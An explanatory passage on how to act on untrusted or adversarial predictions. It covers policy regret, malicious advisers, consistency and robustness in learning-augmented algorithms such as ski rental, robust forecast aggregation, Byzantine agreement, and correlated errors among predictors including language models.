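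The proof needs only one irreversible reaction. Suppose a harbour inspector knows how the owner makes decisions, including the probabilities of any random choice. Before the first day, the inspector works out whether the owner is more likely to protect the boats or leave them out that day. If the owner takes the more likely action, the inspector fines them every day from then on, whatever they do.

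The more likely of the two actions has a probability of at least one half, so the owner expects at least 499.5 fines over 1,000 days. Always taking the other action would have avoided them all. Policy regret from the fines therefore grows in proportion to the number of days. Ordinary regret from the fines is zero, because the fine on any given day is the same whatever the owner does that day. The owner can't learn to avoid the fines, because they have no information before the first day and can't undo that day's choice afterwards.

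An adversary that copies EXP3's calculations can set the loss from each action equal to the probability that EXP3 gives it. EXP3 ends up choosing evenly among the actions and keeps losing at a steady rate, although repeating any single action would have led to almost no loss per round in the long run. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the adversary adapts.

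The user can do better if the adversary has a short memory and reacts only to the user's last m actions. Arora and colleagues have the user repeat each action for a block of more than m rounds, then update on the block's average loss. After the first m rounds of a block, the adversary is reacting only to the current action, so the remaining rounds show the loss from always taking that action. For a bandit problem with a fixed number of actions, the bound on policy regret over T rounds grows as T^(2/3), compared with √T for ordinary regret. With 1,000 times as many rounds, the first bound grows about 100-fold and the second about 32-fold.

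### Malicious advisers who know the algorithm

An adviser can also react to the user, for example by telling the truth until the user trusts them. *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) studies a user with two advisers. One is honest and has a fixed chance of being right, say 90%. The other is malicious and knows the true outcomes, the honest adviser's accuracy and the user's algorithm. The user takes a weighted average of the advisers' yes-or-no predictions and multiplies an adviser's weight by a fixed factor each time that adviser is wrong.

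If the malicious adviser has to commit to a plan in advance, lying every time is close to the best they can do. Etesami and colleagues see this as a weakness of the algorithm, since a naive liar does almost as much damage as a sophisticated one. But the damage is small because the liar loses influence quickly. If the user halves an adviser's weight after each mistake, their formula implies that the liar adds only about 1.3 units to the 100 that the user would expect to lose over 1,000 rounds by following the honest adviser alone.

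A malicious adviser who adapts can do more harm. *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) describes a simple strategy for a malicious adviser alongside one honest adviser. The malicious adviser lies when they have half the total weight. If the honest adviser is right, the malicious adviser's share falls to a third. The malicious adviser then tells the truth until the honest one makes a mistake, which restores the share to a half, and lies again.

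When the honest adviser is right 90% of the time, the malicious one lies on about one day in ten and raises the user's average loss from 0.10 to 0.115. Bayraktar and colleagues prove that no malicious strategy can raise that loss above 0.19 in the long run. Etesami and colleagues show how to compute the malicious adviser's best adaptive strategy in time that grows with the cube of the number of rounds.

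This doesn't contradict the regret bound, because halving weights after every mistake amounts to a fixed learning rate of about 0.69, which makes the term ηT/8 grow in proportion to T. Bayraktar and colleagues show that lowering the learning rate over time, to √(8 ln 2 / t) in round t, brings the average loss back to 0.10 in the long run. With this schedule, the user's expected loss over a million rounds exceeds the honest adviser's by at most about 1,180, whereas the simple attack on the fixed rate adds 15,000. Over 1,000 rounds, however, the guarantee allows an excess of 37, more than the 15 that the attack adds under the fixed rate. Ordinary regret can be read here as the loss the user would have avoided by always following the honest adviser, because neither the outcomes nor that adviser's errors depend on what the user does.

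Other work limits total corruption instead of modelling the adviser's strategy. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (2026) considers a learner who recommends actions and tries to infer an expert's goals from the expert's actions. Sometimes the expert's action is worse, by the expert's own standards, than the learner's recommendation. If these shortfalls total at most C, and d numbers describe the expert's goals, the learner's regret is at most proportional to d + C, regardless of the number of rounds. But if the expert falls short by a fixed amount on a fixed share of rounds, C and the bound both grow with the number of rounds.

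## Consistency and robustness: how far to follow one untrusted prediction

Regret bounds help a user who can spread mistakes over many rounds. A user who gets one prediction, has no record of the predictor's past accuracy and cannot repeat the decision needs a different guarantee. Computer scientists study this case under the name "algorithms with predictions", usually without assuming anything about how accurate the prediction is.

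They judge a rule by its cost divided by the lowest cost anyone could have achieved with hindsight, so a ratio of 1 is perfect. Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, define two measures on this scale, and a survey by Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, adds a third:

- Consistency is the highest ratio the rule can reach when the prediction is exactly right.
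- Robustness is the highest ratio it can reach when the prediction may be anything, including a lie by someone who knows the outcome.
- Smoothness describes how the ratio grows with the size of the error.

### The ski-rental problem

A skier doesn't know how many days the season will last, but a predictor forecasts it. Renting skis costs 1 a day and buying them costs 10. Renting throughout is cheaper if the season lasts fewer than ten days, and buying at the start is cheaper if it lasts more than ten. At exactly ten days, the two cost the same.

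A skier who believes the forecast buys skis on the first day if the forecast is ten days or more, and otherwise rents all season. If the forecast is right, the skier pays as little as possible. If the forecast is long but the season lasts one day, the skier pays 10 instead of 1. A forecast that is too short can do more harm, because the skier never stops renting. A 100-day season then costs 100 instead of 10, and the ratio grows without limit as the season gets longer.

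A skier who ignores the forecast can rent for nine days and buy on the tenth. A season of up to nine days then costs the minimum, and any longer season costs 19, which is 1.9 times the minimum. Whatever the price of skis, this method costs at most twice the minimum.

Kumar and colleagues propose a rule between these two, with a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1, where a lower value means more trust. If skis cost b, the skier buys at the start of day λb after a forecast of at least b days, and at the start of day b/λ after a shorter one, rounding up to whole days. With b = 10 and λ = 1/2, the skier buys on day 5 after a long forecast and on day 20 after a short one.

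| Days in season | Best cost | Believe a long forecast | Believe a short forecast | Ignore the forecast | λ = ½, long forecast | λ = ½, short forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 14 | 5 |
| 9 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 14 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 19 | 14 | 10 |
| 19 | 10 | 10 | 19 | 19 | 14 | 19 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 19 | 14 | 29 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 19 | 14 | 29 |

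If a long forecast is right, the skier pays four days' rent plus 10, or 1.4 times the best cost. If a short forecast is right, the skier pays the best cost. After a long forecast, the worst outcome is a season that ends on day 5, just after the skier has bought. The skier then pays 14 instead of 5, or 2.8 times the best cost. After a short forecast, the worst outcome is a season of 20 days or more, when the skier pays 29 instead of 10, or 2.9 times the best cost. Kumar and colleagues prove that the ratio is at most 1 + λ if the forecast is right and 1 + 1/λ if it is wrong. When λ is one half, these limits are 1.5 and 3. This skier's ratios are slightly lower because time is counted in whole days.

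They also prove a limit that depends on the error in days:

ratio ≤ 1 + λ + error / ((1 − λ) × best cost)

Suppose the forecast is ten days and the season lasts eight. At a setting of one half, the formula limits the ratio to 2, and the actual ratio is 14/8, or 1.75.

Following the forecast is also a smooth rule, since its cost never exceeds the best cost plus the error in days. But the error can be arbitrarily large, so the cost can be too. Zhao and colleagues therefore warn against mistaking a smoothness bound for a robustness guarantee.

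### Why the trade-off cannot be escaped

Suppose the forecast is 100 days. On day 5, a skier whose season will last 100 days has the same information as one whose season ends that evening, so a rule without randomness must pick the same buying day for both.

| Buying day | Ratio if the season lasts 100 days | Ratio if it ends on the buying day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
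| 5 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Buying early saves rent in the long season but wastes more money in a short one. Buying after day 10 is worse in both columns. Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, use this argument to show that, when skis are expensive, any deterministic rule with a consistency of 1 + λ has a robustness of at least about 1 + 1/λ, so no deterministic rule can beat both of Kumar and colleagues' limits.

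Choosing the buying day at random can lower the skier's expected cost when the forecast is right. If skis are expensive and the skier accepts an expected cost of up to 3 times the best possible, a randomised rule can bring it down to 1.22 times the best when the forecast is right, compared with 1.5 times for a rule with a fixed buying day. Wei and Zhang prove that no randomised rule can do better under the same cap. These expected costs assume that nobody sets the length of the season after seeing the random draw.

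The same conflict arises when large consumers buy electricity. *Peak-Aware One-Way Trading* (Bibbens, Lechowicz and colleagues, 2026) studies a buyer who needs a fixed amount of energy by a deadline. The buyer pays the market price plus a charge based on the largest single purchase, so buying everything in one cheap period incurs a high charge.

Suppose there are 100 periods and the price of the full amount can vary between 0.5 and 120. The peak charge is 50 times the share bought in the busiest period. For the first fifty periods the price is 39, and the advice is to spread the whole purchase evenly over them, at a total cost of 40. Two futures are possible:

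- The price rises to 120, so the advice was perfect. A buyer who wants to pay at most 1.5 times the cost of following it, or 60, must buy at least half the energy early, because buying half at the later price would already cost 60.
- The price falls to 0.5. The half bought early has cost at least 20, but waiting and spreading the purchase over the last fifty periods would have cost only 1.5 in total. The buyer therefore pays more than 13 times the best cost.

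Bibbens and colleagues prove a general version. Let κ be the highest possible price divided by the sum of the lowest price and the smallest possible peak charge. A buyer who never pays more than 1 + ε times the cost of the advice must have a robustness of at least κ/(12(1 + ε)). They also give a rule that matches the best possible trade-off up to a constant factor. At looser consistency settings, the rule follows the advice only while the running cost of doing so stays within a budget. Averaging the advice with a cautious plan does much worse, because the buyer still pays for a fixed share of the advice's peak.

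In tests on past prices from four US grid regions, the researchers based the advice on day-ahead market prices. This advice was so good that following it blindly worked very well, and the rules that used it came within about 20% of the lowest possible cost on average. When the researchers mixed in the worst possible advice, the cost of blind trust rose in proportion to the share of bad advice, while the cost of their own rule rose more slowly.

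### Rules tuned to the forecast

Consistency and robustness are worst cases over all forecasts, so a rule with the best possible pair of values can still waste money after some forecasts. In *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, Li, Christianson and Li (2025) look for rules that, whatever the forecast, cannot be improved on both measures at once.

After a short forecast, their skier buys on day 10 instead of day 20. This costs the same if the forecast is right, and lowers the worst ratio from 2.9 to 1.9. At a setting of one half, if the forecast is between 10 and 14 days, the skier waits to buy until the day after the predicted end of the season. For a forecast of 12 days, this costs 12 if the forecast is right and at most 22 if it is wrong, so the ratios are 1.2 and 2.2, compared with 1.4 and 2.8 under Kumar and colleagues' rule. For longer forecasts, both rules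 buy on day 5.

However, the tuned rule is more sensitive to small errors. If the forecast is 12 days and the season lasts 13, a skier following the tuned rule buys on the last day and pays 22, while the older rule costs 14. If the forecast is 9 days and the season lasts 12, the tuned rule costs 19 and the older one 12. The tuned rule is therefore a poor choice for a skier who expects the forecast to be roughly right but seldom exact.

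Researchers call a rule brittle if a tiny prediction error can take it from its best guarantee to its worst. According to *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), in some problems avoiding brittleness means giving up the best possible trade-off between consistency and robustness.

Li and colleagues show how allowing for forecast errors changes the guarantees for a seller who must accept one of a series of offers. The offers lie between 1 and 100, and the seller has a forecast of the highest. Suppose the forecast is 9 and the trust parameter is one half. The seller holds out for 9, but if the best offer is 8.9, they may have to settle for 1. To allow for errors of up to 0.5, the seller should hold out for 8.5. The best offer is then at most 1.12 times the sale price if the error is within the tolerance, and at most 11.8 times in any case. Without the tolerance, the bounds are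 1 for an exact forecast and 11.1 in any case, so the tolerance weakens the guarantees only slightly in this example. *Pareto-Optimality, Smoothness, and Stochasticity in Learning-Augmented One-Max-Search* (2025) adds smoothness to consistency and robustness as a third criterion for the same problem, and proves that one rule achieves the best possible combination of all three for some robustness targets.

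### Guidance that is sometimes hostile

The error in a predicted ski season can be measured in days, but it's less clear how to measure the error in advice about which file to delete. Dallot, Emek and colleagues (2026), in *Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance*, avoid this problem by having the predictor suggest an action at every step. Each suggestion independently has the same probability β of being bad. Good suggestions come from a helpful guide who knows the whole future, and bad ones come from an adversary who also knows it. An algorithm's performance at β = 0 is its consistency, its performance at β = 1 is its robustness, and the values between show how performance declines. In some earlier models, each prediction also had a chance of failure, but the bad predictions were random, which leaves out systematic errors.

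Their method can be added to almost any existing algorithm. At each step, the user adopts the suggestion with probability τ if the original algorithm might have chosen it, and otherwise acts as the original algorithm would. Here a higher τ means more trust.

One application is a computer's cache, a small, fast memory that must discard a page whenever it fetches a new one. Suppose the cache holds 100 pages and τ is one half. Over a long run, the computer fetches at most 4 times as many pages as the best possible plan if every suggestion is good, and at most about 21 times as many if every suggestion is bad. Without suggestions, the same algorithm fetches at most about 10 times as many.

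The adversary in this model chooses the content of the bad suggestions but not their timing, so the model doesn't cover a source that waits to lie until it would do the most damage. Dallot and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of independent failures is a limitation, and that the model suits long sequences better than one-off problems such as ski rental. It would classify a single forecast as either good or bad, without distinguishing an error of one day from an error of fifty.

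### Who sets the trust parameter

The user has to choose λ before learning how large the error is. Kumar and colleagues advise a low λ if the user trusts the predictor and a high λ if the user wants to be cautious, but a user who doesn't know the predictor's track record has little basis for choosing between them. If the same decision recurs, the user can learn from the results, as with the regret methods.

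Users may know more about the losses they can bear than about the predictor. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi, 2025) describes the choice in terms of those losses. To keep the ratio at or below r, the skier must buy between 10/(r − 1) and 10(r − 1) days into the season, and the best achievable consistency is r/(r − 1). A skier who can bear 3 times the best cost can buy as early as day 5 and get a consistency of 1.5, while one who can bear 6 times can buy on day 2 and get 1.2.

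A skier who can estimate how likely the forecast is to fail can instead weight the two columns of the earlier table of buying days by those odds. If the forecast is 100 days and the skier sees a 10% chance that the season will end on the day they buy, buying on day 3 gives the lowest expected ratio, 1.48. If they put that chance at 30%, day 6 is best.

Shen, Vitercik and Wikum (2025), in *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions*, object to using one trust level for every prediction, because many predictors report their confidence with each prediction. Their rule uses a calibrated probability v that the season will last more than ten days. If v is at most 80%, the skier rents for ten days before buying. If v is higher, the skier rents for 10√((1 − v)/v) days before buying, which is 3.3 days at 90% and one day at 99%. The average ratio is at most 1.8, and no deterministic rule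 has a better guarantee for every calibrated predictor.

If the probabilities aren't calibrated, this rule has no limit on its worst ratio. Allowing for a calibration error of up to 0.1 lengthens the rental period for a 90% prediction to 4.5 days and limits the ratio to 4.3, even if the prediction is arbitrary. If the error could be a third or more, the skier should ignore the prediction. Checking calibration requires a record of past predictions, so this method is of little use when the skier first encounters an unknown predictor.

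*Learning-Augmented Ski Rental with Discrete Distributions* (Kang, Park and Fan, 2025) replaces the trust parameter with a prior over the length of the season. The skier buys as soon as the expected remaining rent is at least the price of skis. In simulations with skis costing 100, the skier paid about 1.02 times the optimal cost when the prior was accurate. Errors in the prior raised the cost by 5.3% on average and by 18.7% in the worst case tested.

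Kang and colleagues state that their rule minimises expected cost, but this isn't true for every prior. Suppose skis cost 10 to buy and 1 a day to rent, and half of all seasons last 2 days and half last 20. The expected rent on the first morning is 11, so under the rule the skier buys at once and pays 10. Renting for two days and buying on the third, if the season is still going, would cost only 7 on average.

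Such a forecast may also be slightly wrong. If the short seasons really last 3 days, a skier who buys on day 3 pays 12 in every season. *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (Cui and Dinitz, 2026) therefore proposes finding the best buying day for the predicted distribution and then waiting about √b days longer, here until day 6. This raises the average cost from 7 to 8.5 if the forecast is right, but lowers it from 12 to 9 if the short seasons last 3 days.

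Their full rule also brings the purchase forward when the forecast makes it unlikely that the original buying day will be reached. The rule's extra cost over the best policy for the true distribution grows at most in proportion to √b if the forecast is right, and to b log b however wrong it is. No rule with the same guarantee for correct forecasts can have a robustness bound that grows more slowly. These guarantees don't require a trust parameter, but Cui and Dinitz add one for users who want a stricter limit on the worst case.

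Angelopoulos and colleagues give two more ways to choose among rules with the same robustness limit. In the first, the user specifies how much errors of each size matter, then picks the rule that stays closest to an ideal rule that knows the season's length but must respect the same limit. If errors can be of any size and all matter equally, the chosen rule is again to buy on day 10, whatever the forecast. In the second, the user specifies how risk-averse to be, for example by minimising the average cost over the worst tenth of outcomes. This requires a probability distribution for the season's length, and the user still has to decide how much weight to give the bad outcomes.

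## Combining several predictors when some are corrupted

A user with several predictions of the same event can compare them and often reach a safe decision without finding out which are wrong.

Suppose the boatyard owner receives five forecasts that put the chance of a storm tomorrow at 10%, 11%, 12%, 15% and 100%. The last comes from a corrupted predictor, meaning one that is faulty or adversarial, but the owner doesn't know this. If the owner acts on the mean, which is 29.6%, they protect the boats because it is above the 20% threshold. The median, or middle forecast, is only 12%, so acting on it would mean leaving the boats out. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest, gives 12.7%.

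The three rules differ more if other predictors also start reporting 100%, beginning with the one that gave 15%:

| Predictors reporting 100% | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.6% | 12.7% | 12% |
| 2 | 46.6% | 41% | 12% |
| 3 | 64.2% | 70.3% | 100% |

Statisticians compare such rules by their breakdown point, the smallest share of corrupted reports that can push the result as far as an adversary likes. If five predictors estimate a quantity with no upper limit, such as the cost of storm damage, one corrupted report can raise the mean without limit, so the mean's breakdown point is one in five. The breakdown point is two in five for the trimmed mean and three in five for the median. Probabilities can't exceed 100%, so one corrupted predictor in five can move the mean by at most 20 percentage points, but that may be enough to change the decision.

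As long as most predictors are honest, the median stays between the lowest and highest honest forecasts, but an adversary can still move it within that range. If the honest forecasts are 10%, 12%, 25% and 30%, a fifth report of 0% makes the median 12%, and a fifth report of 100% makes it 25%. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), point out that a few traitors can change the result of a majority vote only if the loyal voters are almost evenly divided, and argue that neither decision could then be called bad. That argument is reasonable when the honest forecasts are all near the threshold for acting, but less so when two of them are 1% and the other two are 90%.

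The median also ignores a predictor that is right when the others are wrong. If the forecast of 100% came from the only predictor with a working radar, the owner would still leave the boats out and lose 100. With a long record, the owner could learn how much weight to give each predictor, or use cross-calibration to find the informed one. The methods below are for a user without such a record.

### Honest predictors with unknown overlap

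Even honest forecasts are hard to combine if the user doesn't know how the predictors' information is related. *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the long-run chance of rain is 30% and two predictors with independent evidence both forecast 50%. Each has evidence that raises the chance from 30% to 50%, so together their evidence raises it to 70%. The same two forecasts would imply a 30% chance if the long-run chance were 70%, because each predictor would then have evidence against rain, and a 50% chance if both had relied on the same satellite picture.

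In *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2018) look for aggregation rules with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the rule's expected squared error minus that of someone who sees all the predictors' evidence and knows how the pieces are related. It equals the average squared gap between the rule's forecast and that person's, so a regret of 0.0225 means a typical gap of 15 percentage points.

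If the user knows nothing about how the predictors' evidence is related, the best rule is to always forecast 50%, which has a regret of 0.25. To see why, suppose two predictors each see a different coin toss, and a storm comes exactly when the coins differ. Each predictor forecasts 50%, although their combined evidence determines whether a storm will come.

Arieli and colleagues show that a user can do far better with two predictors if one of them knows everything the other does, even if the user can't tell which. Simple averaging has a regret of 0.0625, because one predictor may know the outcome while the other knows nothing and forecasts 50%, which puts the average 25 points from the truth. The best rule gives more weight to forecasts near 0% or 100%, since a better-informed predictor tends to be more certain. A forecast x gets a weight proportional to 1/(x(1 − x)), or to the square root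 of this if the forecasts are more than 40 points apart. For forecasts of 10% and 30%, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, and the combined forecast is 16%. This rule's regret is 0.0225, the lowest that any rule can guarantee.

If the two predictors have independent evidence, a user who knew the long-run chance of a storm could combine the forecasts perfectly by Bayes' rule. Arieli and colleagues suggest using the average of the two forecasts in place of the unknown long-run chance, which gives a regret of 0.0260. They lower this to 0.0250 by adjusting this estimate slightly, and prove that no rule can have a regret below 0.0225. Guo and colleagues treat the problem as a game against nature and compute a rule with a regret of 0.0226, which is nearly the lowest possible.

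Adding predictors doesn't improve this guarantee. As the number of independent predictors grows, the lowest possible regret approaches 0.25, the same as for always forecasting 50%. Suppose three-quarters of a large group forecast 75% and the rest forecast 25%. This pattern can mean that a storm is certain if storms come half the time, but that the day will be calm if they come 70% of the time. Someone who knows the long-run chance of a storm can read the pattern almost perfectly, but a user who doesn't know it may learn nothing.

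Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, remove another assumption. In the earlier work, perfect evidence would show for certain whether a storm was coming. In theirs, even perfect evidence may leave the chance at, say, 20% or 90%, and the user doesn't know these values either. They combine two forecasts with this formula:

ln(odds of combined forecast) = α × [ln(odds of first) + ln(odds of second)]

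Suppose the long-run chance is 80% and two predictors with independent evidence each forecast 89%. The correct combined forecast is 94%, but setting α to 1 gives 98.5% because it counts the long-run chance twice. Chen and colleagues recommend an α of 0.585, which gives 92% here. With that α, the worst-case regret is 0.0255, compared with about 0.030 or more for the older rules they tested. No rule can get below 0.0234. In the original problem, the same formula with a different α has a regret just below 0.0226.

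How well predictions can be combined also depends on what the user asks the predictors for. Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues (2025), in *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries*, note that under some natural assumptions, no way of combining forecasts beats following a predictor chosen at random. They show that asking the predictors extra structured questions reduces the error in proportion to the number of questions. *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics* (2026) considers predictors that report ranges. With four predictors, ranges meant to contain the outcome at least half the time are useless in the worst case and the user should ignore them, whereas median estimates are always of some use.

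### What calibrated forecasts reveal together

If the user knows that every predictor is calibrated, the pattern of their forecasts can reveal more than any one of them. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* gives an example that fits the boatyard:

| Part of the season | First forecast | Second forecast | Actual storm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| Middle third | 33% | 33% | 0% |
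| Last third | 67% | 33% | 67% |

The second predictor gives 67% only in the first third, so storms must come on 67% of those days. The first predictor gives 33% in both the first and middle thirds, so there can't be any storms in the middle third. An owner who follows either predictor alone protects the boats every day and pays 20 a day. An owner who uses both leaves the boats out in the middle third and pays 13.3 a day on average. An owner who used only the mean or median of the two predictions would miss this, since both are 33% in the middle third.

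Calibration usually leaves several storm rates possible for each combination of forecasts. The rule chooses the actions with the best worst-case result across all these possible rates, and it guarantees at least as much as following the best single predictor. The user can compute it by linear programming, although the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of predictors. The rule also relies on every predictor being calibrated, so a single predictor that misreports can invalidate the reasoning behind it.

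The combined forecast may not itself be calibrated. In the example, averaging gives a 50% chance of a storm on days when storms occur 67% of the time. *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (2026) therefore requires the combined forecast to be calibrated and about as informative as the predictors' evidence allows.

### A known fraction of adversaries

Guo and Kong (2025), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, study a user who has n predictors and knows that k of them are adversaries, but not which ones. Each honest predictor reports "yes" if its evidence points towards a storm and "no" if it points towards a calm day. The honest predictors are equally accurate, but the user doesn't know whether they tend to make the same mistakes. The adversaries know the outcome and all the honest reports, and can coordinate. The user sees only the number of "yes" reports. Regret is how much worse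 the user does than someone who sees only the honest reports and knows exactly how they are related to the weather.

Suppose first that the loss is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, counting a storm as 1 and a calm day as 0. If there are few enough adversaries, the best rule is a trimmed mean. The user discards k "yes" reports and k "no" reports, then forecasts the share of "yes" among the rest:

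forecast = (number of "yes" reports − k) / (n − 2k)

The forecast is 0 if there are k or fewer "yes" reports, and 1 if there are k or fewer "no" reports. With ten predictors, one adversary and seven "yes" reports, the forecast is 6/8, or 75%. The user doesn't need to know how common storms are or how accurate the honest predictors are.

If an honest predictor is wrong with probability e and a fraction γ of the predictors are adversaries, the worst-case regret is

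e × (1 − γ) / (1 − 2γ)

Suppose storms are as likely as calm days and honest predictors are right 90% of the time:

| Share of adversaries | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.11 |
| 20% | 0.13 |
| 30% | 0.18 |
| 40% | 0.30 |
| 44% | 0.50 |

The formula grows without limit as the corrupted share nears one half, but the user can cap regret by ignoring the predictors and giving the same forecast every day. In this example, doing so keeps regret at 0.50 and beats the trimmed mean once the share passes 44%. That threshold is lower when storms are rare. If they come on one day in ten, the threshold falls to zero, because an honest "yes" then raises the chance of a storm only to 50%.

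Regret depends on the share of adversaries, not their number, so adding honest predictors doesn't help if the number of adversaries grows in proportion. In the worst case, nearly all the honest predictors make the same mistakes. For example, one of ten predictors might be an adversary. On 89% of storm days, all nine honest predictors say "yes", and on the rest only one does. On 89% of calm days, none of them says "yes", and on the rest eight do. The adversary says "no" before a storm and "yes" before a calm day, so on both kinds of day the user sees either nine "yes" reports or one. Any decision rule will then be wrong at least 11% of the time. A hundred predictors with ten adversaries can produce the same pattern on a larger scale.

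The user may have to guess k. Guo and Kong find that regret grows roughly in proportion to the error in the guess, but guessing too low does more harm than guessing too high. With 100 predictors, ten adversaries and the same accuracy as before, the regret is 0.11 if the user discards ten reports of each kind, 0.12 if they discard fifteen, and 0.16 if they discard five.

Under squared error, the best rule is more cautious and requires more knowledge. In the example with ten predictors, the forecast rises from 11% with at most one "yes" to 89% with at least nine. To calculate these limits, the user needs to know the storm rate and the predictors' accuracy. Without that knowledge, the best forecast is always 50%.

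If the user must choose a single answer, the best rule is to discard up to k reports of each outcome and follow one of the rest at random. This also works for more than two outcomes if there are few enough adversaries. Suppose ten predictors forecast calm, five forecast a gale and two forecast a hurricane, and three of the seventeen are adversaries. The user discards three reports of calm, three of gale and both of hurricane, then chooses calm with probability 7/9 and gale with probability 2/9.

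Guo and Kong also tested their rules on 100 image classifiers plus added adversaries. When the adversaries always contradicted the honest majority, the rule for squared error did better than averaging and slightly better than a majority vote. When only a few adversaries were added and they answered at random, plain averaging did better because the robust rule was too cautious.

### Why one liar can be enough

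These guarantees rely on the reports being simple and the honest predictors being equally accurate. If predictors report full probabilities and some have much more information than others, a single adversary can make all the forecasts useless.

Guo and Kong prove this with a simple case. Among a thousand predictors, one honest predictor knows whether a storm is coming, and forecasts 100% if it is and 0% if it isn't. One adversary always reports the opposite. The other 998 are honest but know nothing, so they forecast 50%. The user sees the same set of forecasts whether or not a storm is coming, and can do no better than 50%. With more than two possible outcomes, the number of adversaries needed is one less than the number of outcomes, however many honest predictors there are.

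The same result holds if the predictors have independent evidence. Under squared error, one adversary can raise the worst-case regret to 0.25, however many predictors there are.

In general, the danger depends on how much a small group of predictors could change the ideal forecast. If k predictors can change it by at most S, the worst-case regret under squared error is at most S². An honest majority therefore protects the user only if no important evidence is confined to a few predictors.

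### When the parties must relay reports

In the cases so far, one user hears every report directly. The requirement is stricter when several parties must act together and relay messages to each other, because a dishonest party can send each of them a different report.

Lamport and colleagues describe a commander who sends an order to other generals. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All the loyal generals must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's order. If they can send only unsigned messages, this is possible only if more than two-thirds of the commander and generals combined are loyal.

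With three generals, one traitor is enough to prevent agreement. Suppose the commander tells the first lieutenant to attack, but the second lieutenant claims that the order was to retreat. There are two possibilities:

- The second lieutenant is lying, and the first must attack because the commander is loyal.
- The commander is the traitor and gave the two lieutenants different orders.

The first lieutenant can't tell these cases apart, so they must attack in both. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant must obey an order to retreat. If the commander is the traitor, one loyal lieutenant therefore attacks and the other retreats.

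A fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order they received, then follows the majority of the three versions. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two correct versions. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and get the same three versions, so they make the same choice. For m traitors, there must be at least 3m + 1 generals, and the lieutenants need to relay messages for more rounds to check what each of them passed on.

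Ten parties can therefore tolerate three traitors, whereas a user who hears ten forecasts directly can take a median that tolerates four corrupted ones. Even approximate agreement, such as on a time of attack to within ten minutes, requires more than two-thirds of the generals to be loyal. If messages are signed and nobody can forge or alter them, the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are. They will then act on the same reports, but those reports may still be false.

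### When predictors fail together

A limit on the share of corrupted predictors is useful only if the user has reason to think the share will stay below it. Suppose each of five predictors fails on 10% of days. If they fail independently, at least three fail together on 0.9% of days. If they all depend on one satellite feed and fail only when it does, all five fail together on 10% of days. Even if the feed causes only a fifth of each predictor's failures and the rest are independent, at least three fail together on about 2.5% of days.

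Engineers face the same problem when they run several versions of a program and accept the majority answer. This method assumes that independently written versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. According to the engineer and writer Jack Ganssle, 27 programmers wrote versions from the same requirements, and each version went through a million tests. Many failed in the same way on the same inputs, and the researchers rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Other researchers replied that better development practices could make failures independent, and cited their own experiments.

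In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that for systems that must almost never fail, no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak.

Shared errors also limit the value of honest predictors. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. If every pair of predictors has errors with correlation ρ, then N equally accurate predictors are worth

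N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones when the user averages them. With a correlation of 0.25, even a million predictors are worth fewer than four.

Taking the median doesn't remove a shared error. If every forecast is 10 points too low, so are the mean, the trimmed mean and the median. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured this effect by asking 15 language models to estimate 529 quantities. Repeated answers from the same model had errors with a typical correlation of 0.91, so thirty answers were equivalent to only 1.1 independent ones. Combining thirty answers typically reduced the error by 1.7%, whereas answers that were independent and unbiased on each question would have reduced it by at least 74%. Mixing models helped only a little, because errors from different models had a correlation of 0.59. When copies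 of a model discussed their answers, the spread shrank by 93% but the shared error remained, so close agreement between such predictors is weak evidence that they are right.

Predictors can share errors even if they have no obvious connection. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models from different companies, with no publicly known link, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so choosing the most accurate predictors may make a group less diverse.

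A user who knows which predictors share a source can count them as one. Suppose three of the boatyard's five predictors use the same feed, which breaks and makes them all report 100%, while the other two report 10% and 11%. The median of the five is 100%, but it drops to 11% if the owner counts the three as one. This works only if the owner knows about the shared feed, and an adversary that controls several predictors has an incentive to make them look independent.

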